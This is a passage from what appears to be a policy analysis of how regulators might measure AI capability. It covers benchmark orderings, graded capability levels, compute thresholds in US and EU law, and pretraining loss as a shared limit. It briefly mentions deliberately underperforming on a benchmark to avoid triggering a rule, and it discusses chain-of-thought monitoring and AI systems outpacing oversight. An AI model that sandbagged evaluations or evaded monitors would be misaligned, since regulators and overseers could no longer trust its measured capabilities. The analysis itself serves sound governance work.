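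The lenient wording suits a regulator who cares only about across-the-board advances, but a developer could avoid triggering it by making its model do badly on one benchmark. The strict wording also catches models that are better in only one area, but it produces more false alarms. If each of ten benchmarks has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing an improvement, about 40 per cent of models that are no better than the reference will trigger the rule. The regulator can reduce false alarms by requiring a clear margin, or by applying the rule only to the few abilities that could cause serious harm.

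A partial order can also define a group of most advanced models without naming a single leader. A regulator could require outside testing for every model that no other model dominates. This would cover both the best model for programming and the best for biology, without deciding which is more capable. The group could become very large if there are many benchmarks, because a model that leads on even one can't be dominated.

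## What can graded levels of capability do?

When models are scored on many benchmarks, a regulator may be unable to rank most pairs of them. Graded levels simplify the comparison: experts describe a few stages of an ability in words, from basic to advanced, and place a system at the highest stage it reaches. A law can attach a duty to a level, as AI developers do in their own safety policies, without assuming that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Outsiders also learn more from a level than from an index score, because the level comes with a description of what the system can do. How far they can trust the level depends on who assigned it and on what evidence.

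### Levels assigned by experts

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They consist of nine five-level scales for abilities such as language, problem solving, social interaction and manipulating objects. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information in a web search, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

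According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters behind the scales and another 25 reviewed them. The experts used formal tests where these existed, along with competitions and studies of individual systems. They filled the gaps with their own judgement, which matters most for abilities such as creativity and social interaction that have few formal tests. The ratings date from November 2024 and put AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes the review process but gives no figure for how often experts working separately would choose the same level, so readers can't tell how likely it is that an ability rated 3 could have been rated 2.

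A regulator would also struggle to apply these ratings to a particular model, because they describe the state of the art across all AI systems. The OECD warns that any one system may lack some of the abilities described at the level its field has reached. Each scale combines several dimensions, so a model with some level 4 abilities and a gap at level 3 doesn't fit any single level.

The ratings also go out of date quickly. They predate GPT-5 and all later models, and the OECD said in *From PISA to AI* that they needed updating and that it planned to update them in early 2026.

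### Levels defined by human percentiles

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Level 1 is roughly the performance of an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require a system to reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults with the relevant skill, and level 5 requires it to outperform everyone. The paper rates narrow and general systems separately, placing the Go program AlphaGo at level 4 among narrow systems and ChatGPT at level 1 among general ones.

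They chose these examples themselves and left the design of a full test to later work, so the scheme had no independent raters whose agreement could be checked. The OECD objects that "outperforms 100% of humans" is abstract and hard to measure in practice.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind proposal, is more specific about the evidence. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. People and AI systems would attempt the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, and an outside party would audit the results. Each system would get a percentile for each faculty but no overall score. The proposal does not require a system to beat the best person in the sample, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. It still lacks many of the tests it needs, especially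 for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues also use a different comparison group from Morris and colleagues, replacing skilled adults with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A model that beats 99 per cent of that sample at chemistry might beat only half of professional chemists, so it would be at level 4 against the sample but level 2 against the chemists.

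### Levels assigned to tasks

Evaluators can also grade the tasks and work out a system's level from the tasks it solves. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), using a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the time a task takes. Each rubric runs from level 0, for no demand, to level 5 and above, with three example tasks per level. A language model, GPT-4o, used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

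To check the ratings, five of the researchers used the rubrics to rate a sample of 50 questions for each kind of demand, with three people rating each question. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On this six-level scale, ratings of 3, 3 and 4 score 0.89, and ratings of 2, 3 and 4 score 0.66, so people often differed by a level. The raters then discussed the larger disagreements and settled the smaller ones by majority. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86, which is good by the usual standards, although people who had not worked on the project might agree less.

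A system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, but it still fails many questions at level 4.

The main advantage is that the result depends much less on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62 per cent of the natural-science questions correctly. If evaluators added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, its average would drop below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its measured ability. Adding new models doesn't change a system's measured ability either, because the method uses only that system's answers. The demand levels also predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that worked directly from the wording of the questions. This is evidence that the levels capture something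 real about difficulty, though it doesn't show that the steps between them are equal.

### Ten domains and one percentage

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also start with a list of abilities but add up the scores. They define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. Each domain counts for 10 per cent of the total, and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

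This approach has the advantage of fixing the breadth of the test in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a developer can't pass by excelling on a favourable subset, because the ten domains come from an existing theory. But the paper finds it unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify.

The scoring relies on judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a system by hand and readers can decide whether the grades are reasonable. The lack of a fixed dataset makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two graders may reach different totals. Burnell and colleagues also object that existing efforts of this kind don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

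The total can hide serious weaknesses. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average wrongly lets strengths make up for such a failure. He instead combines a range of averages, from the ordinary one to others that give low scores much more weight. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24 per cent and GPT-4 scores 7 per cent.

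Fourati supports the lower figures by noting that they are closer to the models' scores on difficult reasoning benchmarks. This is weak evidence, since percentages on different tests need not match. His measure also depends heavily on how it treats a zero. One of his averages, the geometric mean, is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Replacing its zero with 1 per cent would raise the mean to about 39 per cent.

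Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of the criticism. They say that equal weights are one choice among many, and that a system with a score of 90 per cent but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They sensibly recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total. The domain scores are also more useful than the total to a regulator, who usually wants to know about particular abilities.

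### Why levels can't be averaged

Averaging is even harder to justify when the scores are levels. Suppose Model X is at level 3 in two domains, and Model Y is at level 1 in one and level 4 in the other. With the obvious labels, 1 to 5, X averages 3 and Y averages 2.5. The labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 preserve the same order, but with them X averages 4 and Y averages 4.5, so the ranking of the two models depends on the choice of labels.

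| | Levels | Average with labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average with labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3 and 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Model Y | 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

X has the higher average with the first set of labels and Y with the second. If the levels represent only order, neither set is more correct. The second set would suit someone who thinks each level is worth twice the one below.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that can rank systems differently depending on the value given to its middle rating. It rates each cognitive domain, and a combined sensory and motor domain, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average cognitive rating and the sensory and motor rating each count for half the score. A system with full cognitive marks and no sensory or motor ability scores 0.5, the same as a system rated 0.5 on everything. If the middle rating were worth 0.4 instead,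 the second system would score lower than the first, although neither had changed.

In 2026 the OECD used its levels in a similar way, comparing AI's levels in the nine domains with the levels that occupations require and combining the results into an "AI Capability Gap index". Any index that adds up differences between levels counts a two-level gap in one domain the same as one-level gaps in two others. This may be good enough for a rough picture of which jobs AI is closest to being able to do, but small differences between occupations could depend on the numbers used to label the levels.

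A regulator can avoid averages by setting a separate condition for each domain. "At least level 3 in both domains" covers X and not Y, and "level 4 in either" covers Y and not X. Both statements stay true under any labels that keep the order. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a system reaches an overall level only if its worst result in every family of tests passes a threshold. Such a rule doesn't need equal steps between levels, but someone has to choose the thresholds. It suits a certificate of general competence better than a danger warning, because a system with one very dangerous ability and one weak one would stay at a low level.

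### The same problem in risk matrices

Companies and governments have long combined levels in risk matrices, which are grids with levels of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The colour of each cell shows how urgent a hazard is. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox compared these ratings with expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

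In one of Cox's examples, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each counts as high above 0.5. A hazard is a low risk if both are low, a high risk if both are high, and a medium risk otherwise. Suppose the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every hazard, so the likelier ones are less severe. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 rates as medium, and its expected loss is 0.035. Another, with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35, rates as low, but its expected loss is 0.14, four times as large. Every medium hazard here has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so a manager who dealt with the medium risks first would do worse than one who chose at random.

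Cox also calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He concluded that people should use them with caution and explain the judgements behind them.

Defenders reply that such extreme cases are less common in practice. In 2015 Siamak Vatanpour, Steve Hrudey and Irina Dinu tested a matrix on infections from blood transfusions, where, as in Cox's example, more severe outcomes are less likely. They confirmed the problem but found that its practical scope was limited. They recommended keeping matrices, but only to inform decisions. That seems reasonable for a first discussion of priorities, but companies would contest a legal limit based on such judgements.

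Another defence is to design the levels better. In 2012 E. S. Levine recommended logarithmic scales for risk matrices. If each level on the likelihood and severity scales is ten times the one below, adding the two level numbers corresponds to multiplying likelihood by severity. The sum then ranks hazards by expected loss, apart from differences within a level. This works because probabilities and losses are quantities with known units. To do the same for AI, evaluators would need levels of capability that correspond to such a quantity.

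### Can the steps be made equal?

Zhou and colleagues say they designed ADeLe's levels as a ratio scale, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10 can solve a task at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They also note that researchers often treat ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales. But this convention for choosing statistics can't make the steps between levels equal.

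They explain "twice as demanding" as halving the log odds of success. This doesn't fit the curves they use to estimate ability. On those curves, Llama, with a natural-science ability of 4.3, has a better than even chance of success at level 3 and a worse than even chance at level 6. Its log odds therefore go from positive to negative when the level doubles, whereas halving a positive number leaves it positive.

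The rule of thumb is more promising because it ties levels to something people can count. But equal steps in rarity are only one option, as the table shows for three tasks.

| | 1 person in 10 succeeds | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Second step divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of ten | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Standard deviations above average, on a bell curve | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 0.73 |
| Percentile | 90 | 99 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

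The counts of people are the same in every row, so they can't show which row represents equal steps in ability.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ADeLe's levels follow the rule of thumb. The researchers collected questions with known human success rates from school assessments, reasoning tests and a large British health study. Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world population, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how that population would do. They gave the models each question, its success rate and a description of the people who had answered it.

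They checked this method by having the models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as younger people. On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for assuming that the whole sample would do as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the unadjusted subgroup results correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. Estimating results for the whole world is even harder, and there are no true figures to check against.

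If the rule of thumb were right, each extra level would make success ten times rarer. Romero and colleagues estimated a separate factor for each group of demands.

| Demand | How many times rarer success becomes per level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (time needed) | 32 | about 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | about 290 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | about 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 26 |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | about 1 |

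A one-level lead in attention can't be treated as equal to a one-level lead in knowledge. For social cognition, success even became more common at higher levels, probably because there were few difficult questions. Romero and colleagues suggest moving some levels and writing harder tasks for others. Their factors could also put the scales in a common unit, but each factor comes from fitting a straight line, which assumes equal steps within a scale.

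Evaluators could test that assumption on AI systems with the conjoint method described earlier. Suppose Model B does as well on level 3 tasks as Model A does on level 2 tasks, and as well at level 4 as A does at level 3. The step from level 2 to 3 and the step from level 3 to 4 then offset the same advantage of B over A, so the two steps are equal. The same would have to hold, at least approximately, for other pairs of models and for the remaining levels.

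Comparing steps across domains also requires a common measure. The rarity of a skill among people can serve as one, but it depends on what people happen to learn. If schools started teaching a rare skill, tasks that require it would drop a level without becoming any easier for a machine. A scale calibrated this way would therefore have to name its reference population and year. Rarity is also a poor guide to danger. Perhaps one person in 1,000 can multiply large numbers in their head and one in 1,000 can culture a dangerous virus, but a regulator has no reason to treat an AI system's progress in the two as equal. For a rule about risk, steps would be equal only if each added about the same amount of potential harm, which neither human test results nor the rubrics measure.

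## What does a limit on training compute measure?

Most laws on advanced AI attach duties to training compute rather than to measured capability or harm. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model that takes more than a stated number of FLOP to train, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, falls under the law whatever its benchmark scores.

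Training compute, unlike capability scores, lies on a ratio scale, with a true zero and a fixed unit. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, because they have to reserve chips well in advance, whereas they can run a benchmark only once the model exists. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. According to One Useful Thing's *A new generation of AIs*, each tenfold increase in compute typically improves performance by the same amount. At that rate, doubling the compute gives only about 30 per cent of that improvement.

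### Counting the operations

For language models, researchers use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. The model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per parameter for each token.

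Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and only those 37 billion count when calculating its training compute.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
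| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| 6 × N × D | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Compared with 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 times | 0.33 times |
| Compared with 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.38 times | 0.03 times |

An auditor can check a developer's declared training compute against its hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 110 days to train Llama 3.1 405B. If the developer's electricity bills and chip rentals suggest a much longer run, the declared total omits some of the computation.

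The formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. They may also use other models to write synthetic training data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 1 × 10²⁵ on synthetic data. The total exceeds 10²⁶ only if the synthetic data is included. So a legal limit needs rules for which operations to include, even though operations are easy to count.

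### The thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first important compute threshold in the United States. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The second threshold was lower because the same amount of compute can be more worrying in one field than in another. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

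The EU AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Its legal category is general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a model belongs to it if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Compute above 10²⁵ only creates a presumption that a model has them. (The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure, 10²³, as one sign that a model is general-purpose at all.)

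A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that a provider can know this before training begins, because it allocates the compute in advance. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, as EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* had set out.

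A provider may contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

Under the recitals of the EU's AI Act, training compute includes compute used for pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. If a smaller model is derived from a larger one, the larger model's compute counts too, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August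 deadline* explains. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Those developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report. They must also tell the state about serious incidents. The law covers developers that have only "initiated the training" of such a model (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

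No California official can extend the law to a model below the compute threshold. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by excluding models below the threshold and removing a power for the Attorney General to make adjustments by regulation. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, but according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

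New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 would have covered models distilled from a frontier model (trained on its outputs) if the compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Its duties begin in January 2027 and include reporting safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has since passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them limits how much compute a developer may use.

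### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds of this kind in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute was the best available initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, not that it measures risk well. In their view, evaluations of those models should then determine which precautions are appropriate. They favored compute as a filter because it correlates with capability, developers can calculate it early, outsiders can verify it, and it tracks cost. Universities and small companies can't afford the largest training runs, so a high threshold excludes them without a separate exemption.

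This argument is strong if the filter errs by catching harmless models rather than by missing dangerous ones. Later tests can clear a harmless model, though the developer loses some time and money, but a dangerous model that the threshold misses may never be tested again. A first filter should therefore be set low enough to catch too many models. In the EU, the Commission can still designate a model that the threshold misses, whereas in California the legislature would have to change the law to cover it.

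Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, reached a much less favourable conclusion in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the formula above, the Llama model took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly a fifth of the 3.8 × 10²⁴ or so used for Falcon.

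Hooker also objected that no model in use at the time had reached the 10²⁶ figure in Biden's order, so the rule addressed speculative future risks instead of existing harms. This seems to be her weakest point, because a rule meant to give warning has to be in place before the models it covers. By late 2025, outside analysts thought a few models had passed 10²⁶. The risks have also become less speculative. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), models have since found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and broken into external databases.

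She recommended replacing fixed thresholds with moving ones, such as a percentile of the compute used for recent models, and combining compute with other indicators of risk. A moving threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable as training runs grow. But it would still pick out the models trained with the most compute, so it would miss a small model that outperforms them unless regulators also used other indicators.

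### How quickly the figure loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied where such gains come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall,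 or 1.9 times as efficient each year.

The table shows what either rate would do to a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Years after the law is written | Compute needed for the same capability, at 1.9 times a year | At one halving every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

Neither rate is a safe basis for a schedule. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the Californian threshold, and some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, in which one method makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large runs 4 times as efficient. A regulator who wanted to lower the threshold as efficiency improves would need measurements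 at the scale of the threshold, which only the largest developers can make.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that the developers with the most compute benefit from better methods too, as Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023. Those developers will usually reach a new capability first, and smaller developers will follow as the cost falls. A compute threshold can then still identify the first models with a new capability, even if it can't stop the capability from spreading afterwards, as long as the leading developers keep making very large training runs.

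Distillation helps smaller developers catch up sooner. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter model. The model solved 47 per cent of problems from a hard American mathematics competition after large-scale reinforcement learning. It solved 73 per cent after training instead on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, so most of the work had already been done in developing R1.

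The EU's rule about derived models deals with this when the developer of the small model also owns the large one or openly builds on it, but it does little against secret copying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts that harvest a model's outputs, which let companies imitate leading models for a fraction of the time and cost. Someone who copies a model this way doesn't know how much compute went into it and doesn't want to declare it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' work. Distillation is only one way they follow it. They also adopt methods that the leaders have already shown to work.

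California and the EU both count reinforcement learning as training compute, but an operation used for it can improve a model more than one used for pretraining. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5, because it had concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller model. OpenAI hasn't published either figure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the faster growth of its capability index to roughly when the leading developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

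Those models also use compute every time they answer, and none of these thresholds includes it. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model solved 74 per cent of problems from the same competition with one attempt each. It solved 83 per cent when it gave the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a scoring program chose among 1,000. The training compute was the same in all three cases. A law can hardly count the compute used for answers before a model is released, because the amount depends on what users are willing to pay. The cost limits how many people can use a model this way, but it would not stop a well-funded attacker with one important problem to solve.

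### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it had released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them considerably less. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said on social media that some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability. The figure also appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. The article is mainly about whether pretraining loss would make a better limit. In early 2025, Anthropic had told One Useful Thing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger.

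*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays McCandlish's clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. That makes it close to the total that California's law uses. It is less clear whether Anthropic included the compute for synthetic data, which could matter for a model near the threshold.

Anthropic also said "most" without naming the models. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest releases, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10²⁶. His estimates also show that 10²⁶ operations can represent quite different amounts of hardware, because the laws count 16-bit and less precise 8-bit operations equally, although chips typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time.

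According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan attributes the low totals to algorithms that have improved so fast that total training compute is now a much worse guide to capability than pretraining loss. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it made no effort to slow down. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and synthetic data consume so much of it. Laws that count only the compute used in a single training run omit the compute used to discover how to make that run more efficient.

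In California and New York, the filter is therefore already making the more serious kind of mistake. Anthropic probably remains covered, since a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model doesn't apply to models below the threshold, however capable they are. McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

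Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The change seems sensible, and the revenue test would still protect small companies. But at the rates in the table above, a tenfold reduction would offset only two to four years of efficiency gains. The legislature would soon have to act again, unless it gave someone the power to designate individual models, as the Commission has.

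The disclosure also complicates proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model takes less compute than negotiators assumed, more clusters could be used to train one in secret. Nesov answered that the risk depends on how much compute the truly dangerous capabilities need, which may still be above 10²⁶.

In November 2026, a panel convened by California's governor recommended, among other measures, that the state be able to cap how much computing power a company uses to have AI systems do AI research, as Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Compute measures the target of this rule more directly, because the aim is to limit the amount of automated research rather than to guess how capable one model is. The cap would also cover the experiments that a limit on single training runs leaves out. It would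 still loosen in effect over time, because better AI systems would get more research results from the same compute.

### An exact count and a wrong order

The two models in the worked example show the problem most clearly, because their developers published the numbers needed to calculate training compute. Llama 3.1 405B used more than 11 times as much as DeepSeek-V3, and no reasonable change in accounting would reverse their order. But in DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same as Llama on MMLU (88.5 per cent against 88.6) and higher on difficult science questions (59 against 51) and competition mathematics (90 against 74).

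Training compute is a ratio-scale measure of arithmetic, but it isn't even a reliable ordinal measure of capability, at least for models from different developers or years. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ falls between these two models, so its presumption covers Llama and not DeepSeek-V3. Moving the threshold can't correct this, because any threshold between the two would cover the weaker model and not the stronger one.

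## Could pretraining loss serve as a shared limit?

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which is one result of training rather than an input like compute. A developer with better methods can reach the same loss with less compute, so a limit on loss, unlike a limit on compute, wouldn't loosen as training becomes more efficient. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who prefers loss to compute for this reason.

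### From probabilities to loss

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The loss on a whole text is the average over its N tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

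Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The table shows how two invented models predict a short piece of code, "for item in basket".

| Token | Model A's probability | −ln p | Model B's probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| item | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| in | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| basket | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Loss (average) | | 0.83 | | 0.66 |
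| Perplexity | | 2.3 | | 1.9 |

On average, Model A is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. The whole difference between the models comes from one hard token.

Loss also measures compression. An ideal compression program that used the model's predictions would need twice as much space to store a text with a loss of 0.8 as one of the same length with a loss of 0.4. Loss is therefore a ratio-scale measure of compression, just as FLOP are a ratio-scale measure of arithmetic, but that doesn't show that loss even ranks systems by capability.

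### Pachocki's proposal

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss. His article, which OpenAI published, gave the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further. OpenAI measured these losses on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data.

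| Loss | Perplexity | Model | New abilities, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A later model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Future models | Unknown, but he expects them to be transformative |

Pachocki thinks of AI development as two processes. Pretraining creates a model with latent abilities that nobody can reliably predict, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw those abilities out. Loss measures the first process, and OpenAI has tracked it for years while benchmarks were replaced. The tests that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4, because models had reached the top scores.

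Pachocki also considers the matter urgent. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year, but the breakthroughs began only when it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, with models discovering better ways to train their successors, and he doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

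He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which companies would commit not to cross until they reach a concrete safety milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Once companies reached the milestone, they could move to the next limit.

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. Companies use different test texts and training data, which makes their losses hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning. And the lowest achievable loss is unknown, because part of any text is unpredictable even in principle.

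A fixed limit works only if companies can measure loss consistently and a lower loss means a more capable model. A cap on how far loss may fall each year would also require that equal falls in loss correspond to equal gains in capability.

### Can companies compare their losses?

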